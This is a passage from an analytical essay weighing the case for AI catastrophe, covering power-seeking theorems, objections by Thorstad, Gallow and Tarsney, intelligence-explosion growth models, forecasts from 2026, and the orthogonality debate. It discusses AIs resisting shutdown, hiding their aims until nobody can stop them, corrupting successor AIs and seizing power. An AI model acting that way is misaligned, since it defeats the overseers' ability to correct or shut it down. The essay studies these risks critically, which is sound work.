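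The definition also does not imply that optimal agents usually seek power. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the action leading to greater power is best only a third of the time.

The later paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents are optimal. It shows that many ways of making decisions lead to similar tendencies, as long as they are "retargetable". Roughly, this means that rearranging the rewards can redirect the agent from one choice to another, and that there are more ways to redirect it towards the options that give it power than away from them. This answers the objection that no real AI is optimal, but it doesn't tell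 us which of the possible goals a real AI will have.

### Whether the theorem applies to real AI

Thorstad makes three objections to using the 2019 theorem as an argument for catastrophe. The first is that it supports the wrong premise. An AI that avoids shutdown need not want to disempower anyone. If an AI were already trying to take control, its resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't turn it off, but not why it was trying to take control. Power in the formula is just the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could want that ability to help people or save the whales.

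To get from their theorem to catastrophic pursuit, Turner and colleagues could argue that an agent best keeps its options open by taking resources from people. But Thorstad notes that getting rid of people could also remove options, because the agent would have fewer others to deal with. I think he is right that the theorem doesn't establish catastrophic pursuit. The theorem could still matter for safety, because developers may be relying on being able to switch off a machine whose goals turn out to be slightly wrong.

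Thorstad next objects that a simple redesign would remove the threat. Suppose developers replace the shutdown state with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland. The agent can move between any two of these states in a single step but can never leave the network, and it does only harmless things there, like counting sheep. If the network is big enough, it contains copies of both rooms. By the same theorem, most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. If we believe real agents would go there, we have an easy way to make them harmless.

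But a clever agent might realise that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and treat them as one. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but points out that it undermines the original argument. If one shutdown state and a thousand equivalent ones should lead to the same behaviour, we can learn little about what the agent will do by counting states. The earlier example of 1,000 goals had the same problem, since dividing the good goals into variants changed the odds even though the AI stayed the same.

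Dreamland probably wouldn't tempt a paperclip maximizer, because it contains no paperclips. Someone who thinks AIs will mostly have goals about the outside world can still expect them to avoid both Dreamland and shutdown. That assumption about their goals is reasonable for machines that people build to do jobs there. But the theorem was supposed to hold without assuming anything about what the goals concern.

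His last objection is that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about the agent. He imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3, the upper and lower states of the left-hand room at 2 each, those of the right-hand room at 1 each, and everything else at 0. Its values are (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1), listing shutdown first, then the starting state, the left-hand room and the right-hand room, with each room's entrance before its other states. This agent shuts itself down. Swapping the 3 with the last 1 gives (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3), and the agent goes right. Swapping it with the first 2 instead gives (2, 0, 0, 3, 2, 0, 1, 1), and the agent goes left.

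There are 1,680 ways to arrange those eight numbers. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, shutting down is the single best choice in 321 of them, or about 19%. If somebody chose an arrangement at random, the agent would therefore probably have a different favourite or at least an equally good alternative. But the agent in the example has one particular arrangement, which makes it want to shut down, and the other 1,679 give it no reason to do anything else.

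The count would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements. Thorstad argues that this is often implausible. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think a slightly different upbringing would have reversed those numbers. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more arrangements in which he commits crimes, but doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They say in a footnote that some arrangements may be more likely than others. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

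This seems the most serious of the three objections, because it would remain even if someone proved a similar theorem about taking over the world. But it doesn't show that a trained AI would be willing to shut down. Thorstad thinks a superintelligence would need only modest moral learning to see that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. Even if that is true, the AI would also have to care about doing what is better.

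Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), an earlier version of his paper, makes the related objection that the theorems ignore how designers choose an AI's rewards. We want to know what will happen when designers choose with some care, and such a theorem shows at most that they need to take care. Choosing well could still be very difficult, but showing this would take a separate argument.

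Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to take training into account by considering only the goals for which everything the agent does in the training situations is optimal. In the coin game described earlier, these include both getting the coin and reaching the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on.

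Suppose that shutting down would give the agent a single reward of 10. If it carries on instead, it can reach another state that gives 1 per visit, and it can return often enough for the visits to count as five after discounting, for a total of 5. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down gives 1 and the other state gives 10 per visit, for a total of 50. The swap doesn't affect how well the goal fits the training data, because the agent never visited either state in training.

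If the agent can return to n states often enough, then each goal that leads it to choose shutdown has n counterparts that lead it to avoid shutdown. So at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training data lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That fraction is half when n is 1, 90% when n is 9, and 99% when n is 99.

Krakovna and Kramar turn this share into a probability by assuming that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal at random from those that fit. They also assume a finite environment, a high value of γ, rewards that are never negative, and a new situation from which the agent cannot return to any state it saw in training. They list these assumptions and hope others will relax them. Some could easily fail. For example, if continuing to run brought negative rewards, shutting down might be the best way to avoid them.

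The hardest assumption to accept is that the agent's goal is chosen at random from those that fit its training. The network that learned addition didn't learn a random one of the functions that fitted its examples. Developers can also include shutdown in the training, so that how the agent responds to it helps determine which goals fit. Krakovna and Kramar show that good behaviour in training need not rule out resistance to shutdown later, but the likelihood of such resistance depends on how training generalises, which their model leaves out.

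### What an agent with random goals would do

Gallow argues that even if an AI's goals are random, most of Bostrom's list doesn't follow. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. She is no more likely to want one outcome than another, and we can't infer how much she wants one from how much she wants the other. Gallow proves that, for any two courses of action in a single decision, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one involves gathering huge resources and the other fetching a quart of milk. For example, if she only wants you to have your milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would delay it.

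He does find three biases in what Sia is likely to do. Under an extra assumption about how her desires are distributed, she is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. In one example with three options, she has a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable and a 29% chance of choosing the least predictable. She also tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she can keep her current desires and then choose between A and B, or adopt new ones that will make her choose A. If how much she likes each result is an independent random draw from the same distribution, keeping her desires has a 2/3 chance of being better, because it gives her two of the three possible results to choose from.

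Sia also favours choices that lead to more choices. Suppose she can take one prize today or wait and choose from nine others. If each of the ten is equally likely to be the one she wants most, there is only a 10% chance that she should take the first. But this bias towards more choices can work against survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can either stay safely alive and make no further choices, or play Russian roulette and choose again if she survives. The bias makes her more likely to play roulette.

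Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to say either. Similarly, Sia could be somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, and still be unlikely to do it.

A reader of an earlier draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* found a gap in its argument. In the reader's example, an agent can either make a million small changes to the world or first improve its technology and then make 999,999 larger changes. Even if any two plans are equally likely to appeal to a random agent, nearly all of the best plans may start with improving technology. Similarly, any two foreign holidays might be equally likely to be a stranger's favourite, but most foreign holidays still begin with a trip to the airport.

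Gallow replied that he wasn't sure what would happen in the commenter's example. More plans might begin with gaining power, which would make that first step more likely, but those plans might also leave more to chance, which would make it less likely. The commenter then suggested a version with no uncertainty and the same number of actions whatever the agent did first, so that neither bias would apply. I think the commenter was right. The proof that any two plans are equally likely to be preferred doesn't show how most of the best plans begin, and instrumental convergence is largely a claim about how they begin. The objection doesn't refute Gallow's point that power isn't always worth what an agent must give up to get it.

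In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney partly defends the thesis. He considers an agent that makes a series of choices, perhaps with chance events between them, and ends up with one of several outcomes. Its preferences among the outcomes are random. It has more power when it can give those outcomes a wider range of probabilities. If one option lets the agent do everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it, though it may have no use for the extra possibilities. If the option expands what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is practically certain to prefer it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Money, energy and computing power might come close to doing this.

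Tarsney's results support some of the items on Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died, so survival takes away few options and normally adds some. Free information doesn't take away any, because the agent can ignore it. These results are consistent with Gallow's examples, in which gaining power means giving something up or the agent cares about how it achieves an outcome. Tarsney admits that most real choices involve trade-offs, so one option will rarely include everything that another offers.

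He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what random agents will tend to prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers the first option, which guarantees this, while the second gives it at most an 11/12 chance. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second option, which gives it a 3/12 chance of that outcome instead of 1/9. So we can't say which option gives more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, without knowing something about the agent's goals.

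Even when an agent seeks power, it doesn't necessarily leave others with less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each go along with anything the others suggested, so each has complete power over the toppings. Agents compete for power, at least partly, when they want different things and won't give way, which is the situation people fear with AI. Tarsney also gives no argument that the goals of real AIs will be anything like random. If they were, he thinks even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

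Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with that much power can do almost as well as possible by its own standards, whatever they are. Most agents that act consistently on their goals would therefore be tempted to seek such power, unless they already expected to get nearly everything they wanted or would have to give up too much in the attempt. An AI that was one of many powerful agents, and could gain only a little more influence by taking large risks, might do better by pursuing its goals in other ways. How much we can infer from the thesis about an AI's behaviour therefore depends partly on how capable that AI is compared with everyone who might stop it.

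## What rapid capability gain adds

An AI with terrible goals can do little harm if it is weak. If a chess program had the goal of ruling the world, its user could just close the program. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence are claims about what goals an AI might have and how it would pursue them. Rapid capability gain adds a reason why people might be unable to stop it. Yudkowsky's version of the premise covers both AIs improving very fast and AIs ending up far more capable than people, which are dangerous in different ways.

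### Speed and final level

Speed is dangerous mainly because people need time to correct mistakes. Suppose developers take two years to find and fix a flaw in an AI's goals. If its capability doubles every two years, by whatever measure, it will be twice as capable when the fix is ready. If it doubles every three months, it will be 256 times as capable, and may be able to prevent anyone from applying the fix.

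Rapid capability gain can do harm even if no AI tries to take control. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

A very high final level of capability could be dangerous even if AI reached it slowly. People might spend fifty years handing over the economy and government to machines far more capable than themselves, then find that they couldn't take back control. But anyone who fears this has to explain why nobody corrected the problem during those fifty years.

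In the best-known story, a single AI takes over the world. To do this, it has to become powerful enough to defeat everyone else before other developers catch up or governments react. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, says that people who give up the assumption of an explosive rise need reasons to think that one AI could still get ahead of all its rivals, and that it could destroy humanity with fairly ordinary abilities such as hacking and making money. If the danger is also further off, they need to explain why work on today's systems would help.

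Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, describes another route in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If AIs build their own successors, a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every later one. This depends on how much of the research people leave to AI. The first AI in the chain would not have to be far more capable than people.

### A probability and a date

Rapid gain could be possible, even within likely scenarios, and still have a probability close to zero, so Caplan had asked for a probability with a date. Yudkowsky offered only a planning horizon of 8 to 40 years. To explain why nobody could name a year, he cited the physicist Enrico Fermi in a comment under Caplan's reply. Two years before overseeing the first working reactor, Fermi had thought useful nuclear power was fifty years off. Yudkowsky treated how long the "takeoff" would last, once AI began to pull ahead,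 as largely separate from when it would begin. A geologist can likewise be sure that the next big earthquake will be over in ten minutes without knowing which year it will come. The distinction is reasonable, but Caplan had also asked about the year.

The blogger Scott Alexander has since given the sort of answer Caplan wanted. In *My AI Opinions*, he puts the chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034 at 50%. He gives the same chance that less than ten years will then pass before a "point of no return", after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. If the two are independent, the chance of reaching that point by 2044 is at least 25%. It is probably higher, because Alexander thinks self-improving AI could bring both forward. He calls one of these estimates "hand-wavey". Both concern only what an AI could do, so someone who accepts them still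 has to ask whether it would want to eliminate people.

### The case for an intelligence explosion

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good set out the main reason to expect a fast takeoff. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

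In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers made the argument more precise by assuming that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, AI will be about eleven times as intelligent after 25 generations. As evidence, Chalmers pointed to Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than the average person but helped to invent the computer. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of the field, before anyone had made the easiest discoveries. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was, yet unable to design a computer.

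Recent work relies less on such examples and more on a model from the economics of growth. Ord gives its central equation as

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it is improving. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way and duplicate work. β is above 0 because ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate of A falls over time.

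Once AI can do all the research, L is no longer fixed. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so L becomes C × A, where C is computing power. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which has to be above 1 for an explosion.

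Small differences in these numbers can determine whether there is an explosion. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2, and each doubling of A takes about 7% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take only about fifteen times as long as the first. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, and there is no explosion. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to reach infinity. The equation would have to stop being accurate before that, though possibly only after an enormous improvement.

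Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But they stress that the data are limited, and estimates of this kind are very uncertain. *Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson and a co-author, uses an estimate for software that solves a standard type of optimisation problem. Its 90% range is 0.82 to 2.42, which includes both explosion and slowdown.

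The model also counts copies of an AI as extra researchers. A reader of Davidson's paper objected that a thousand identical copies would all have the same ideas. The co-author replied with the example of Ava, a talented researcher whom a company could duplicate. Her copies could retrain and work on different problems, whereas a company that kept hiring ordinary people would have to accept ever weaker candidates. The reader agreed about the first few copies but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots. The dispute is partly about λ, because a low λ means that extra researchers add little.

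Chips could be a more serious obstacle, because AI researchers have to run experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how easily extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. In its model, an intelligence explosion is possible on a fixed stock of chips if labour can easily make up for the shortage, but otherwise only under conditions in which human researchers alone could have produced one. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that there would be no software-only explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows yet whether smaller experiments would be enough.

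In the simplest models, AI research makes AI cheaper to run, so developers can run more of it, but doesn't make it more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models both kinds of improvement and finds that an explosion requires the returns to each to be above 1, so strong returns to efficiency can't make up for weak returns to capability. Ord, however, treats the efficiency-only models as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on intelligence.

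Ord adds the question of how long each cycle of improvement takes. If every new AI takes three months to train, there can be only four generations a year, and capability can't become infinite in a finite time however large the improvements are. For that to happen, the generations have to keep getting shorter. If the first takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a year. Ord concludes that such runaway growth is harder to get than recent models suggest. He also shows that some growth rates faster than exponential never reach infinity. This is only slightly reassuring, since four very large improvements in a year could still leave people unable to keep up.

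### Thorstad's doubts

Thorstad thinks the claim that AI's intelligence will explode is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. He cites a well-known 1960 paper that extended the trend in world population and predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion. Rapid growth often stops, and Thorstad gives several reasons why AI's growth would stop too.

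One objection is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it led to less than one. The best reply is that β already accounts for this. Drug companies had to hire more people to keep discovering drugs, whereas AI might supply its own researchers. Whether their number would grow fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find depends on r.

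Bottlenecks are another good reason to doubt that progress could accelerate without limit. If developers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit, but not the remaining tenth, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. But at ten times today's pace, ten years of progress would happen in one, which is enough for the dangers that depend on speed. Physical limits raise the same question of where growth would stop. *Rebooting the Singularity* makes the related point that a weaker version of the singularity hypothesis is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying.

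Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength. But the Elo scale is logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

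He is more convincing about a numerical example in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which an AI doubles its intelligence in 7.5 months, multiplies it by a thousand in just under 18 months and reaches infinity at 18. The example assumes that each improvement makes the next one easier. Bostrom based this assumption on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he supposed had come from a roughly constant effort. But the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept the doublings going by spending vastly more on research.

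These objections make an explosion much less certain than Good suggested, but they don't show that the chance is negligible. Thorstad doesn't say an explosion is physically impossible. His main complaint in 2024 was that its defenders hadn't supplied enough evidence.

### One project or many

Even if AI progress speeds up enormously, it might do so everywhere at once. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist and colleague of Caplan's, disagreed mainly about this. They debated it at length on a blog in 2008 and again in person in 2011, and Caplan thought Hanson won.

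Hanson accepted that AI could make the world change quickly. He thought the economy might one day double every few weeks or months, since farming and industry had each made it grow far faster than before. But he objected to the idea that one project could overtake everybody else. He expected advanced AI to consist of many skills and pieces of knowledge, which many teams would gradually build, copy and sell to each other. He therefore expected a team with a clever new idea to get a modest lead, as companies usually do.

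Yudkowsky's best reply was that chimpanzee brains are about a third the size of human ones and broadly similar in design, yet only humans have reached the Moon. If evolution could make that much difference with fairly modest changes, a project that found the right changes to an AI might also get very far ahead. The AI could then use its new abilities to look for more such changes, which evolution couldn't do. Hanson's side can answer that people reached the Moon by sharing what they learned over thousands of generations, which is closer to how he expected AI to develop.

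Events so far fit Hanson's account better in one respect, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report using AI in a large part of their research, and no single project is alone in using the method. But Ord points out that faster progress would widen the gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind. If everyone's progress became ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. A modest lead of the kind Hanson expected could then become decisive.

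### What has happened since 2016

Caplan wrote in 2016 that he would be grateful to have self-driving cars by the time his younger son was old enough to drive, ten years later. Those ten years have now passed. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, but most people still can't buy a car that will drive itself anywhere. Progress has been slower than enthusiasts had hoped, though somewhat faster than Caplan feared.

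In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on one of Caplan's economics exams, he bet that no AI would be able to get A's on most of his exams by early 2029. About two months later, OpenAI's GPT-4 got an A on the same exam. Caplan was surprised, and he is now very likely to lose the bet.

Caplan's bet on economic growth with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, is still open. Caplan gives the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to 2044, the world economy is at least four times as large as in 2024 or at most half as large. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if the chance that one of these outcomes happens is one in six. Quadrupling in twenty years would take growth of about 7% a year, and Karnofsky thinks his side would have lost over every earlier twenty-year period in history. But Caplan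 could win even if AI becomes far more capable than people. He expects AI to be like electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect.

AI has improved most obviously in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls that in 2023 people complained that a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. Ord has objected that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that AI companies don't much need AI to do this. They want methods that measurably improve their models, and looking for those is more like proving a given theorem than inventing a new branch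 of mathematics.

What AI does inside AI companies matters more for the argument about self-improvement. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Companies may have reasons to exaggerate such figures, so an outside check is useful. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees.

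Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica's summary of the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the increase. But the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

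If the pace doubled once and stayed there, each year would bring two years of progress at the old rate. For an explosion, the pace would have to keep rising as AI improves. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent this. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, writes that if the gains compounded, a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year. Much depends on whether the trend continues, and one measured speed-up is limited evidence that it will.

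### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On November 13, he announced that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cited progress in mathematics and signs that AI was already speeding up AI research. One reader who uses AI at work every day replied that he was seeing nothing of the kind. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel partly conceded the point, agreeing that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

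Two weeks later, Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about AI. Erdil puts the chance of an explosion driven by software alone at 10–20% over the next three years, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil sees too little evidence that a fixed supply of chips could support such a long run of improvements. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

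Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In 2025, he and Tamay Besiroglu told Patel that artificial general intelligence would take another three decades, so his timeline also seems to have shortened, though the two milestones may not be quite the same.

Even Erdil's date is earlier than the date that leading AI researchers gave around the time of Caplan's exchange with Yudkowsky. Thorstad cites a survey of highly cited researchers that Müller and Bostrom published in 2016, in which the median respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. An intelligence explosion might begin before human-level AI or full automation, since AI could become very good at AI research before it could do everything else.

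## Whether the three premises together imply a likely danger

Yudkowsky concluded from his three premises that AGI "by default does things we regard as harmful". We can test this inference by looking for a scenario in which all three premises are true but the conclusion is false.

### The same premises in a safe world

Suppose that by 2040 anyone with enough chips could build a paperclip maximizer that would hide its aims and try to take over. Suppose also that AI has gone from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a single year. Most customers want an AI that finishes a job and then stops, so companies mostly sell that. But they also develop a hundred kinds of AI agent that pursue goals for months with little supervision. Because of how companies train these agents, each kind has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending up with a goal that would lead it to seize power. Companies' ordinary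 product tests catch 99% of the kinds that do. The chance that at least one dangerous kind gets through is then about 100 × 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 1,000.

In this world, a machine can have a terrible goal, a machine with such a goal would seek power, and AI improves very fast. Catastrophe is still very unlikely, even though nobody makes a special effort to prevent it, so harm is not the default outcome in either sense of the phrase. Suppose instead that half of the hundred kinds have dangerous goals and the tests miss half of those. At least one dangerous kind would then almost certainly pass. The three premises are true in both worlds, so we can't tell from them which one we live in.

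It is easy enough to write an argument that has no such gap. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, discusses one with two premises: AI will improve until it is extremely powerful, and if it becomes extremely powerful, it will destroy humanity. The conclusion follows, but anyone who doubts it will simply doubt the second premise. To get from Yudkowsky's premises to a likely danger, we need at least four more:

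- Developers will build highly capable AIs as agents that pursue goals.
- Good goals will be hard to instil.
- People won't catch the failures in time.
- The resulting harm will be catastrophic, and not just expensive.

The last of these needs a strong form of instrumental convergence, which Thorstad thinks nobody has established. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the main arguments for catastrophe, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini say that advanced AIs are likely to seek power dangerously only "under certain assumptions".

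The premise about agents is easy to overlook, because a paperclip maximizer is an agent by definition. Joe Carlsmith disagreed about it with Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on a book about AI risk, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith gave the example of squirrels, which hide nuts for the winter but don't work out other ways to survive it. He suggested that an AI might design useful machines in the same narrow way and never consider whether power would help. Soares doubted this. He argued that to design a molecular machine for a particular job in the real world, a system has to concentrate on the few details that affect the result, and he already counted this as planning towards a goal. He thought a squirrel-like way to design such machines, if anybody found one, would be the best hope he knew of for saving the world.

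### Yudkowsky's four reasons

In *So Far*, Yudkowsky went beyond the three premises and gave reasons A to D, which can be read as an attempt to show that good goals are hard to instil and that people won't catch the failures in time.

Reason A was that superhuman intelligence would strain ordinary machine learning as a launch strains a rocket. But the strain may build up slowly, as Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues in the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). If AIs become more capable and general year by year, weaker ones should go wrong in small ways before stronger ones can go wrong in large ways. Engineers would then meet each new problem while it was still survivable. This is less reassuring the faster AI improves, and it doesn't help with problems that appear only above a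 certain level of ability.

Reason B compares AI to a space probe that engineers can't fully test on Earth or repair in flight. Unlike a probe, though, most AIs could stay within their developers' reach for years after launch. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith thinks it plausible that people will contain a series of worsening incidents, such as AIs stealing money or seizing control of infrastructure. Recalls, new laws and international agreements might follow, much as countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after several accidents, perhaps by more than was sensible. Yudkowsky can reply that a clever AI would behave well until nobody could stop it, so these useful early incidents might never happen.

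Yudkowsky considered Reason C, the comparison with codebreaking, the most important. But he also says that the AI won't oppose its makers if they do everything right. The comparison therefore does more to explain why a mistake would be hard to recover from than why anyone would make one. Carlsmith adds that an AI will pretend to be safe only if it cares about being deployed and expects to gain enough from it, and that the pretence also has to fool people who are watching for it.

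Part of reason C does not depend on there being an opponent. Yudkowsky argued that when developers block one bad behaviour, the system may settle on a very similar one. That can happen, but it didn't in the coin game.

Finally, reason D is that developers have weak incentives to be careful. In 2016, Yudkowsky saw people trying to build AGI with less care than engineers take over an ordinary bridge. He was describing a small field at one time, and incentives can change. Carlsmith expects companies to worry about lawsuits, regulation, public anger and their own safety before they release a system they don't trust. Companies also have a more immediate reason to address problems that were remote in 2016 once those problems make their products worse. But a few careless developers may be enough to create the danger. Carlsmith expects the less responsible ones to take the risk first and the others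 to feel pressure to follow.

The four reasons make the dangerous world more plausible than the three premises alone would, though none of them comes with a probability. How much more plausible depends largely on how quickly AI improves and how well people respond to the first failures.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the argument goes wrong even earlier. They reduce it to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises but think the conclusion doesn't follow, because "intelligence" means something different in each.

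They say that "intelligence" in the premise about superintelligence means general intelligence, which covers the full range of human mental abilities. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end. A machine with general intelligence could ask whether its goals were worth having, as people do, while one with only instrumental intelligence could not. But a machine with only instrumental intelligence might not be dangerous. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo plays Go better than any human being and is no threat to anyone, because it has no information about the world beyond the board.

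To become dangerous, a Go program would have to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think of these things would never think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Müller and Cannon consider two ways of repairing the argument. The first is to say that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing for the machine to discover. But people who warn about human extinction would then have to admit that extinction is bad only by their own standards. The second is to say that the machine could see what is right and not be motivated to do it. They think this claim needs a lot of defending, and that anyone who succeeded in defending it would no longer need the orthogonality thesis.

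Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Taking over the world is a matter of finding means to an end, and a machine that is good enough at this would be dangerous. Such a machine could also think about ethics. It could consider whether some things matter more than winning at Go, just as it could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but part of being intelligent is not believing false claims. If "matters more" means "leads to more wins", then nothing matters more than winning. If it means something else, such as being required by the Ten Commandments, the machine might agree that some things matter more and still keep trying to win, because it doesn't care about the Ten Commandments.

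The machine would normally keep its goal, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill, but Häggström allows for exceptions. Suppose a stronger AI captures a paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt nature conservation as its goal. The captor threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find if the maximizer refuses, and offers a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain, Kebnekaise, if it obeys. The maximizer would then change its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

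Häggström concedes that his reasoning would fail if moral realism were true and any sufficiently intelligent being could learn the moral truths and would have to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He also admits that his defence is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which the Tall Order would rule out. One intermediate possibility is that goals might drift towards a small number of stable ones, in which case developers would have to start an AI with goals close to a good stable one.

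Häggström makes the stronger case. Müller and Cannon give good reasons to think a superintelligent machine could question its goals, but their objection defeats the argument only if the machine would reliably replace bad goals with good ones. They also accept that a badly designed instrumental AI could do enormous damage, so people would not be safe even if the objection succeeded.

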